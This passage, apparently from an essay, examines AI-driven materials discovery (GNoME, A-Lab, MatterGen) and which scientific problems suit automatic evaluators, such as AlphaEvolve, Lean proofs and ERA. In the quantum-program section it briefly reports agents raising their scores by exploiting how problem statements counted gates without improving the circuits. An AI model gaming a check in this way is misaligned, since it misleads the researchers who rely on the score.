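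A validation loss also doesn't show why a change helped or hurt. One step in Muon adjusts the strength of an update in each direction, ideally to 1. The standard formula leaves the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. In the August experiment, the model Kimi K3 found a formula that brought them to between 0.98 and 1.00, but the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890. A difference this small could be chance if the two runs used different seeds. If it is real, the more accurate formula trains a worse model, and someone still has to work out why.

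## Are materials that score as stable in simulation useful?

In the search for new materials, the usual score is a calculated energy for a crystal that nobody has made yet, whereas a validation loss comes from testing a model that exists. AI systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals with good scores, and laboratories have made some of them. But the score only estimates stability, and a useful material needs other properties too.

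### Energy above hull

A crystal's energy depends on its electrons, which all repel one another, so the energy can be calculated exactly only for very small systems. *Density functional theory* (DFT) uses the density of electrons at each point instead of following every electron. In principle, the density determines the energy exactly, but nobody knows the full formula, so researchers use approximations called functionals. A DFT program shifts the atoms of a proposed crystal until the forces on them vanish, then returns the energy. The result describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero.

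Researchers usually state this as a *formation energy*, the energy relative to the pure elements, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means the crystal is more stable than the separate elements, but a mixture of other compounds may be even more stable.

Suppose the elements A and B have energy 0, a known compound AB has an energy of −0.50 eV per atom, and a search returns A₃B at −0.23 eV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A. The total energy would then be 2 × (−0.50) + 2 × 0 = −1.00 eV, or −0.25 eV per atom. A₃B is therefore 0.02 eV per atom above the mixture and could lower its energy by splitting up.

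On a graph of energy against the share of B, the lowest-energy mixtures form a line called the *convex hull*. A crystal's height above that line is its *energy above hull*. If this is zero, the calculation predicts that the crystal is stable.

A margin of 0.02 eV is small enough that errors in the calculation can reverse the result. If the true energy of A₃B is −0.26 eV, it is stable. An error in a competitor's energy can have the same effect. If the true energy of AB is −0.44 eV, the energy of the mixture is only −0.22 eV, and A₃B is stable even though its own energy was calculated correctly.

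### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

DFT is too slow to run on every crystal that a program can propose. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, therefore trained neural networks to estimate its results. Their Google DeepMind system, GNoME, works in rounds:

1. It makes candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms. This produced over a billion candidates in total.
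2. Ten neural networks estimate each candidate's energy, and the system keeps those that seem stable or nearly so.
3. DFT calculates the energy of the survivors.
4. The results become new training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for more candidates.

After six rounds, over 80% of the candidates tested with DFT were stable by that measure, up from less than 6% at the start. A second version started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula. Its success rate rose from less than 3% to 33%.

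GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that lay below the hull of previously known materials. Adding them all lowered the hull, so only 381,000 of them remained on it. This also left at least 5,000 known "stable" materials above the hull, and future discoveries could do the same to GNoME's crystals. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), gives 2.2 million as its headline figure and describes 380,000 of the crystals as stable. Later releases also included crystals up to 0.001 eV per atom above the hull, which brought the public list to 554,054 entries, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026).

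Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the crystals with a slower, more accurate functional to test whether the search had exploited errors in the original one. Of the crystals with two or three elements, 84% stayed stable, compared with about 90% of those in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. For crystals with four elements, the figure was 86.8%. If similar proportions held for the rest of the list, 50,000 to 60,000 of the 381,000 would no longer be on the hull. The two functionals gave different results mostly for crystals close to the hull, as the A₃B example would suggest.

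This check still compares one calculation with another. For laboratory evidence, the team searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of published crystal structures, and found 736 that matched GNoME's predictions and that experimenters had made independently. GNoME can therefore find real crystals. The 736 matches don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted crystals.

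### Small errors, many false positives

GNoME's final networks estimate energies with an average error of 0.011 eV per atom. The average error alone is a poor guide to how many crystals a model will wrongly label stable, because that number also depends on how many candidates lie near the hull.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are stable, each 0.02 eV per atom below the previous hull, and a model's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.02 eV. The table shows what happens if the other 900 all lie just above the hull, and if they all lie well above it.

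| Position of the 900 unstable candidates | Stable crystals accepted | Unstable crystals accepted | Share of accepted crystals that are unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV above the hull | 79 | 191 | 71% |
| 0.10 eV above the hull | 79 | fewer than 1 | almost 0% |

The model is equally accurate in both cases. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), a benchmark for models that search for stable crystals, points out this problem and recommends judging models by how well they separate stable crystals from unstable ones, as well as by their average error. The problem is common because swapping similar elements in a stable crystal tends to produce candidates near the hull.

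GNoME screens out its networks' false positives by running DFT on every candidate they accept. The networks' filter can therefore be lenient, and it passes candidates up to 0.05 eV above the hull so as to lose fewer stable ones. However, the loop has no check for errors in the DFT calculations themselves.

### Are the crystals new?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) judged GNoME's predictions by their novelty, credibility and utility. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three standards.

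Their main objection to the claim of novelty concerns *disorder*. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random. A DFT calculation needs a definite atom in each position, so it has to treat the two elements as ordered. For example, GNoME proposed TbSmSeO₂, with terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix. The result would have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known for decades.

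This happened often enough to affect the symmetry statistics of GNoME's list. Assigning similar atoms to separate positions removes some of a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

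Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. But ten is a small sample. Merchant and colleagues had counted over 45,500 new structure types, so at least 12% of the 381,000 crystals should have a new type. If exactly 12% do, a random sample of ten would include none of them 28% of the time. However, some of the 45,500 may be ordered versions of known structures, which software can mistake for new types.

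Other entries were not credible. One formula, TbSmF₃₀, has far more fluorine than the metals can bind, and the proposed crystal contains loose fluorine molecules. The chemist Robert Palgrave gave an even simpler example, H₂O₁₁, in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*

The critics counted 18,138 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the list, and a program could have removed them by checking the formulas.

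Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It said that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals, and that using known structures with different elements was part of the design. That is a reasonable way to search, and Cheetham and Seshadri agree that the method produces credible overall compositions. The dispute is about how many of the results count as discoveries. The TbSmSeO₂ entry may be useful to a chemist who wants to know whether a certain combination of metals and selenium can exist, even if the exact crystal can't be made.

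### The A-Lab's robots

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published alongside the GNoME paper, tested predictions in the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes choose the first ingredients and temperatures. If less than half of the product is the target, another program uses the results to plan a better route.

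The A-Lab ran for 17 days. The team originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets, or 43 with some human help.

A laboratory like this needs an evaluator that can tell what it has made. The A-Lab uses *powder X-ray diffraction*. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The A-Lab reads the pattern in two steps:

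1. For each target, it trains a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals with the same elements. It simulates 200 versions of each pattern to allow for strain, impurities and other flaws. One hundred variants of the network then vote on which crystals are present.
2. A second program adjusts the size of the repeating unit, the amount of each crystal and other settings until a calculated pattern matches the measured one. This is called *Rietveld refinement*.

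A good match supports the target only if no known crystal would match as well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the team had classed as full successes:

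| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit isn't the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the elements are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

For example, the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such peak, so the metals are probably mixed at random.

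The size of the repeating unit supports this. It is 4.214 ångströms (Å) wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it changes roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, a type of mixture chemists have studied for years.

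X-ray diffraction sometimes can't show whether two elements in a crystal are ordered or mixed. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number, so a compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen gives nearly the same pattern either way. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's sample as a known disordered compound plus some tin oxide. They point out that the compound is related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

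### The 2026 correction

In January 2026, *Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The correction replaced "novel" in the title with "inorganic". In the corrected version, Szymanski and colleagues explain that the targets were new to the lab, meaning they were absent from the data used to train its recipe models. They add that others had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

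They also checked the patterns by hand and now count 36 successes among 57 targets, or 63%. For each success, they found that no satisfactory fit to the pattern was possible without the target. Another four products were inconclusive because known compounds could also explain their patterns. The 36 successes aren't the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

The team still counts a product with disordered elements as a success if its crystal structure and overall composition match the prediction. That makes sense for testing whether robots can make a compound with a given composition. But the disordered product may be a known compound, so the 63% isn't a rate of discovery.

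The corrected figure is nevertheless the strongest evidence from 2026 on how often a laboratory can make what a calculation predicts. Its sampling error is about 12 percentage points either way, because there were only 57 targets. The team also chose those targets to be practical. They excluded radioactive, very rare and toxic elements, sulfides, compounds with unusual charges and compounds likely to react with air, and they picked targets whose ingredients were easy to get. A random entry from GNoME's list would probably be harder to make.

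Among the 57 targets, those with better stability scores were not clearly more likely to succeed. But every target was on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it, so the experiment had no clearly unstable compounds for comparison and can't show that stability is irrelevant.

Three of the 17 failures probably came from errors in the calculations. In one case, the robots tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ but kept getting LaMnO₃. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, although chemists have made it many times. If its calculated energy were low enough to match experience, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be on the hull. This is the same kind of error as the one in AB that changed whether A₃B scored as stable.

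### MatterGen and the stiffness of one sample

GNoME looks for stable crystals, and people then have to find uses for them. Microsoft's MatterGen tries to generate crystals with a property the user wants, such as a certain stiffness. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually turns it into a plausible crystal, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. Further training on crystals with known properties lets it aim for the property the user specifies.

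*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) defines a crystal as stable if it lies within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, a standard A₃B would easily meet. Of 1,024 generated crystals, 75% were stable by this standard, but only 3% were below the hull.

In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) found that a simpler method, swapping similar elements in known compounds, produced new stable crystals more often than four generative methods did. But many of the crystals it produced closely resembled known compounds, and the generative methods were better at proposing new structures.

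For a laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues chose TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had generated for a target *bulk modulus* of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists compression. If a material's bulk modulus is 200 GPa, reducing its volume by 1% takes about 2 GPa of pressure, or 20,000 times atmospheric pressure. The sample's measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, about 15% below the target. Its tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed at random, unlike those in the generated crystal.

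Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the sample was essentially a known compound. Chemists first reported an oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. That oxide was also in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check whether MatterGen's crystals were new.

The argument depends partly on how much tantalum the sample contained. MatterGen's formula has one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, so tantalum makes up 33% of the metal atoms. Juelsholt refitted the published diffraction pattern and got 43%, closer to the known compound's 50%. The original fit had assumed that the atoms don't vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimate of the composition. The new fit matched the data better, but Juelsholt acknowledges it could also be wrong, because it required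 a correction for an instrument whose details were never published.

Nobody seems to have reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed. Juelsholt replies that it is just another point in a known series of mixtures, and that a program could propose endless such compounds. The new composition would still be valuable if it had better properties than its neighbours, but the known compound's bulk modulus, 181 GPa, is closer to the target than the new sample's. Coming within 20% of the target is therefore weak evidence that MatterGen can design for stiffness, since a compound from 1971 would have passed the same test.

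Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, except for some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already suspected were ordered versions of disordered crystals. One contested sample doesn't show how often MatterGen rediscovers known materials or how often its new ones can be made.

### What the stability score leaves out

Even if a calculation puts a crystal on the right side of the hull, a useful material has to meet several other requirements, roughly in this order:

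1. **There has to be a way to make it.** The ingredients may first form other compounds that are almost as stable as the target, which leaves little energy to drive the last step. Slow reactions of this kind held up 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failed targets. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the last step released only 0.008 eV per atom on one route. The A-Lab found another route on which it released 0.077 eV, and the yield rose by about 70%. A crystal can also be worth making even though it isn't on the hull. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts indefinitely.

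2. **The atoms have to stay in the predicted order.** Heat favours random mixing. At 1,000 °C, mixing equal numbers of two metals at random lowers the free energy, which determines stability at that temperature, by about 0.076 eV per metal atom. In TbSmSeO₂, where two of the five atoms are metals, this comes to 0.03 eV per atom, more than the margin in the A₃B example. At absolute zero the effect disappears, so a standard DFT calculation misses it.

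3. **It has to survive at its working temperature.** A crystal can melt, change structure or react with air when it is hot. The A-Lab's team checked 432 candidates for reactions with oxygen, carbon dioxide and water vapour at 600 to 1,100 °C, and only 146 passed. These checks were calculations too. A newer version of the laboratory, described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), works without air and can therefore make materials that the first one had to avoid.

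4. **It needs the property people want.** Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions well enough for use in solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the proposed conductors contain elements such as tellurium and iodine. These let lithium move easily, but they also tend to break down at the voltages inside a battery. A material can need several properties at once, and a score for one of them may favour crystals that lack another.

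5. **It has to be affordable.** The A-Lab's team excluded platinum, gold and other scarce elements by hand. A search can also include supply in its score. Zeni and colleagues had MatterGen generate magnets with both a high magnetic density and a low risk of supply problems. This doesn't cover the cost of manufacturing, which depends on a recipe that may not exist yet.

6. **It has to be safe enough for its use.** Excluding toxic elements is easy, and the A-Lab's team ruled out mercury and arsenic, though several of its targets contained lead. Judging a compound by its elements can also mislead. Dissolved barium is poisonous, but patients swallow barium sulfate before some X-ray scans because it hardly dissolves at all.

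## Which problems admit an automatic evaluator?

Whether a problem suits search guided by an automatic evaluator depends mainly on whether a program can read the candidates, whether the score measures what people want, what resources each trial requires, and whether the score reflects partial progress. For example, a program can check a cap set in a moment, but no program can measure how a new crystal behaves in a real battery.

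### Four conditions

A program can read a cap set, which is a list of points, or a sorting routine, which is a list of instructions. Proofs are harder to break into pieces a program can read. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to improve a theorem about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Earlier proofs relied on a small graph but analysed it together with the rest of the argument, so a search could not vary the graph on its own. The team first had to reorganise the proof so that its conclusion depended on numbers a program could calculate from the graph alone.

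The score also has to measure what the scientist wants, which is difficult for messy data such as X-ray images. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVEvolve* that two image-processing programs can score about the same even though one leaves distortions that a scientist would notice at once. If a program has to align two images and is scored on the average difference between their pixels, it could improve its score by blurring both images.

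Cost rules out many other problems. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. At that rate, a search through 5,000 candidates takes 500,000 hours. It would run for about three weeks on 1,000 processors and cost $1.5 million at $3 per processor-hour, which a large company might pay for an important result.

If each candidate needs a week-long laboratory experiment, testing 5,000 candidates one after another takes 96 years. Running 100 experiments at a time cuts this to 50 weeks, but then new results can guide the search only 50 times. Such a problem needs a fast proxy for the experiment during most of the search, with real experiments only for the best candidates.

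Finally, a cheap and exact check isn't enough if the score doesn't lead towards a solution. A *Hadamard matrix* is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, like this one:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − |
| + | − | − | + |

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for one of size 668, the smallest unsolved size at the time, but the search failed. A computer can check a candidate almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Yet the search couldn't even reproduce the known matrix of size 428, whose construction is on the internet. The team doesn't explain why. One reason may be that a matrix with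 nearly all its pairs right can be very different from one with all of them right, so a high score doesn't show that the search is close to a solution. Score shaping can sometimes help, but only if someone finds a score that rises along a path to the solution.

### Restating a problem to make it checkable

A problem that fails one of these conditions may meet it when stated in another form. Nagda and colleagues wanted *Ramanujan graphs* whose vertices can be divided into two groups with as many edges as possible running between the groups. Ramanujan graphs resemble random graphs in a precise sense that a program can check quickly. But finding the best division is slow, because a graph with 100 vertices can be divided into two groups in 2⁹⁹ ways.

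The team therefore had AlphaEvolve propose a graph together with a division, so the evaluator only had to count the edges between the groups. The score is too low if a better division exists, but it can never be too high, so it still proves a lower bound. Earlier researchers had used graphs with at most 12 vertices, and this approach produced graphs with up to 163.

For graphs with four edges at each vertex, the best share of edges between the groups rose from 87.5% to 91.1%. If a conjecture by Kunisky and Yu is correct, no fast algorithm can certify a limit below 91.1% for typical random graphs of this kind. The team also proved that a fast algorithm can certify a limit of 91.6%, which leaves a gap of about half a percentage point.

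### How a gadget proves a hardness theorem

When finding the best solution is NP-hard, people often settle for one that is nearly as good. A *hardness of approximation* theorem limits how close to the best solution a fast algorithm can be guaranteed to get, assuming P ≠ NP. Many of these theorems depend on a *gadget*, a small object that translates one problem into another.

Suppose you have a long list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and want to choose which variables are true so as to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell lists in which all the clauses can be satisfied from lists in which barely more than 7/8 can. To show that shorter clauses are also hard, replace each clause with ten new ones, using an extra variable z:

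- x₁; x₂; x₃; z
- not x₁ or not x₂; not x₁ or not x₃; not x₂ or not x₃
- x₁ or not z; x₂ or not z; x₃ or not z

The table shows how many of the ten are satisfied.

| True variables among x₁, x₂, x₃ | If z is true | If z is false | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

So the best choice of z satisfies 7 of the new clauses if the original clause is true, and 6 if it is false. Nagda and colleagues use this classic gadget as an example, but they print the last three clauses with "not x" in place of "x". That must be a misprint, because if all three variables were true, at most 6 of the new clauses could then be satisfied.

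800 original clauses become 8,000 short ones. If all 800 can be satisfied, so can 5,600 of the short ones. If only 700 can, at most 700 × 7 + 100 × 6 = 5,500 of the short ones can be satisfied. A fast algorithm that always came within 1% of the maximum would satisfy at least 5,544 short clauses in the first case, so it could tell the two cases apart. No such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The gadget is finite, so a program can check it completely, but the theorem covers lists of every length. A gadget that separates the two cases more widely gives a stronger theorem, so the evaluator can use the resulting limit as its score.

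AlphaEvolve's gadgets improved two records:

- **Dividing a graph into four groups.** The aim is again to have as many edges as possible between groups. It is now NP-hard to guarantee more than about 98.7% of the best possible number, down from 98.83%.
- **The travelling salesman problem**, when a detour is never shorter than the direct way. It is NP-hard to guarantee a route less than 1/110, or 0.91%, longer than the shortest. The previous figure was 1/116, or 0.86%.

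The best fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem only guarantees a route just under 50% longer than the shortest, so the new theorem closes about 0.1% of the gap. For three groups, AlphaEvolve's limit of 96.5% improved on the limits from earlier gadgets but not on the record of 94.1%, which came from a different kind of proof.

The four-group gadget was slow to check because it has 19 variables with four possible values each, or about 275 billion combinations. The team had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checking program, which made it 10,000 times faster and cut a check from about three hours to about a second. A faster checker may be wrong, and the researchers found that neither test cases nor a language-model judge was strict enough alone. They used both, inspected the code themselves, and checked the final gadgets with the slow program, so the theorems don't depend on the fast one.

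### Lean as an evaluator

The Lean proof checker can act as the evaluator if people can state exactly what conditions a candidate must meet. They write the statement with gaps for the candidate and its proof, and Lean accepts the completed file only if every step follows. The result is only pass or fail, but the statement can include a number for the search to improve, such as a measure of the resources a program uses.

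Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used this method at Google for quantum computing. An evaluator can't test most large quantum programs by running them, because ordinary computers can't simulate them and no quantum computer is big enough. The team instead gave AI agents a Lean file describing each task. The agents filled in a program, its cost, and proofs that the program was correct and had that cost. A separate checker then confirmed that the agents hadn't changed the statement, the definitions or the permitted axioms.

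The quantity to minimize was the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, multiplied by the number of *T gates*, which are resource-intensive operations on machines with error correction.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | 290-fold |
| Slowing of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
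| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Energies in an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The agents achieved about 260-fold of the 290-fold reduction before they used Lean, by considering only a restricted kind of circuit that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. With Lean, they could also use other kinds of gates, which gave a further 11% reduction. The earlier arcsine circuit dates from 2018, so part of the gain may reflect how little attention the problem had received since. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) recommend such restrictions for other resource-intensive parts of quantum programs, because random tests can then check the candidates.

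The Lean proof was essential for the fusion problem. The program simulates a helium nucleus and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. It works in many small steps, and their number depends on the strongest interaction it has to allow for. The earlier program allowed for impossible states in which many electrons crowd together. The new one moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where at most two can share a point, and limits the interaction in the impossible states.

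This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, but each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together these changes give 12.8 ÷ 1.42 × 5,650 ÷ 4,338 ≈ 11.7, which matches the reported 11.8 apart from rounding.

A Lean proof shows that the program simulates the specified equations to within an error of 0.01 for every physically allowed state of the electrons, and that it uses no more gates than claimed. The reductions are still estimates for a future machine, because nobody has run these programs. The fusion program takes about 10¹¹ T gates and the full calculation repeats it 500 times, while the first error-corrected quantum computers will probably manage about a million operations. The gate count also leaves out the error-correcting code and the physical layout of the qubits. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve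 designed circuits for its existing Willow processor with a tenth of the error of earlier circuits.

People still have to state the right problem. Shirobokov and colleagues had to revise some of their problem statements after agents got better scores by exploiting how the statements counted certain gates, without improving the circuit. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a related risk, that when an AI system translates a proof into Lean, the translation can pass the check even if the original proof was wrong.

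### Software for empirical science

In much of science, the best available evaluator is a set of data. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called ERA for tasks of this kind. A language model rewrites a program, and a tree search picks which version to rewrite next. They tested it in six fields:

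| Field and benchmark | Result | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics: combining single-cell data from different sources (OpenProblems) | 14% above the best published method | 8 minutes |
| Epidemiology: US COVID-19 hospital admissions (CovidHub) | Error score of 26, against 29 for the official combined forecast | 1.2 minutes |
| Forecasting: 97 sets of time series (GIFT-Eval) | Beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard | 53 minutes |
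| Satellite images: labelling each pixel (DLRSD) | Beat results in recent papers | 16 minutes |
| Neuroscience: activity of 71,721 zebrafish neurons (ZAPBench) | Beat earlier methods, using separate models for the first time step and later ones | 3.2 hours |
| Numerical analysis: 19 integrals that a standard routine gets wrong | 17 correct to within 3% | 1.5 minutes |

These trials are cheap enough for long searches. The COVID-19 searches tried 2,000 programs each, which takes about 40 hours of computing.

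The genetics result is well supported. The program has to remove technical differences between batches of data without erasing real differences between cells. The search used 40,000 cells from one dataset, and the final test used 1.7 million cells from six others. The best program combined two published methods, and the researchers confirmed that the combination accounted for much of the gain.

The COVID-19 result is weaker. ERA made its forecasts after the season was over, using figures as of 1 May 2025, while the official forecasters had only the figures available each week. In a separate test on three weeks in April, the ERA model that had done best over the whole season scored 14.39, worse than the official forecast's 12.85. Fourteen other ERA models beat the official forecast, the best with 11.63. But with dozens of models tested and only three weeks of data, some may have done so by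 chance.

Even a reliable score of this kind measures only how well a program predicts or processes data. Aygün and colleagues distinguish this from discovering why something happens. They mention a study that used their system on a simulated zebrafish brain whose true mechanism was known. Without guidance, the search found models that predicted well by using statistical shortcuts. It recovered that mechanism only when the researchers supplied the wiring diagram.

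The team has also used ERA on a problem without data, finding a formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space. The evaluator scored each proposed formula by comparing it with a precise numerical calculation at random settings. Aygün and colleagues say that designing a score for a new problem takes expertise and usually several attempts.

### When the decisive test is physical

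A protein is easy to write down as a string of letters, but only an experiment can show whether it binds to its intended target. Suppose each AI-designed protein has an independent 10% chance of binding. A laboratory would then need to test 29 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. Real success rates vary between targets, but the calculation shows why AI design can work even when each protein needs a physical test. The system has to choose designs well enough that dozens of experiments suffice instead of thousands. The experiments are then used to test the finished designs, not to guide every step of the search. A protein that binds may still be useless as a drug if it breaks down in the body or causes harm, just as a crystal that scores as stable may be useless in a battery.

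### Is the class narrow?

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve as a system for "general-purpose algorithm discovery and optimization", and a *Nature* headline called it a general-purpose science AI. Davis replied that the range of suitable problems was "remarkably narrow" even within mathematical AI. He quoted Simon Frieder's prediction that people would use AlphaEvolve only for the "narrow slice" of tasks they can present as problems to solve through code. Davis also saw little reason to expect it to be useful in sciences other than mathematics.

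That last doubt now looks too pessimistic, since ERA used a similar method and did well in genetics and neuroscience. Formal proof has also widened the class of problems that admit an automatic evaluator. Google (2026) reports that a team of AI agents solved seven open problems, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof was more than 40 pages long and passed a check in Lean.

Agents can also help write evaluators. In CVEvolve, a scientist describes the data and the aim in ordinary language, and an agent writes the scoring program. A separate agent tests the results on data that the first agent never sees, which helped Du and colleagues avoid programs that overfit the development data. But an agent can misunderstand what the scientist wants, and a held-out test that uses the same mistaken score wouldn't reveal the error.

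Frieder's description still fits all these cases, because someone had to turn each problem into code before the search could begin. But people and agents can now do this for many more problems than in 2025. The table compares some typical problems.

| Problem | Evaluator | Cost per trial | What a pass proves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set | Exact check | Under a second | A set this large exists | Whether a larger one exists |
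| Hardness gadget | Exact check | About a second for 19 variables | A limit on fast algorithms, unless P = NP | The true limit |
| Quantum program | Lean proof and a cost count | Mostly the work of finding a proof | It meets the stated task at the stated cost | Whether a real machine can run it |
| Sorting routine | Exact check and timing | Seconds | It sorts correctly and was fast on the test machine | Speed on other machines |
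| Training recipe | Validation loss | Five minutes in Karpathy's loop | One model predicted the test text better | Results for larger models |
| Forecasting program | Past data | Minutes to hours | It predicted those data well | Causes and future changes |
| New crystal | Simulated energy | One simulation | The model predicts stability | Whether anyone can make or use it |
| Protein that binds a target | Laboratory test | One experiment | It binds under test conditions | Safety and effects in the body |
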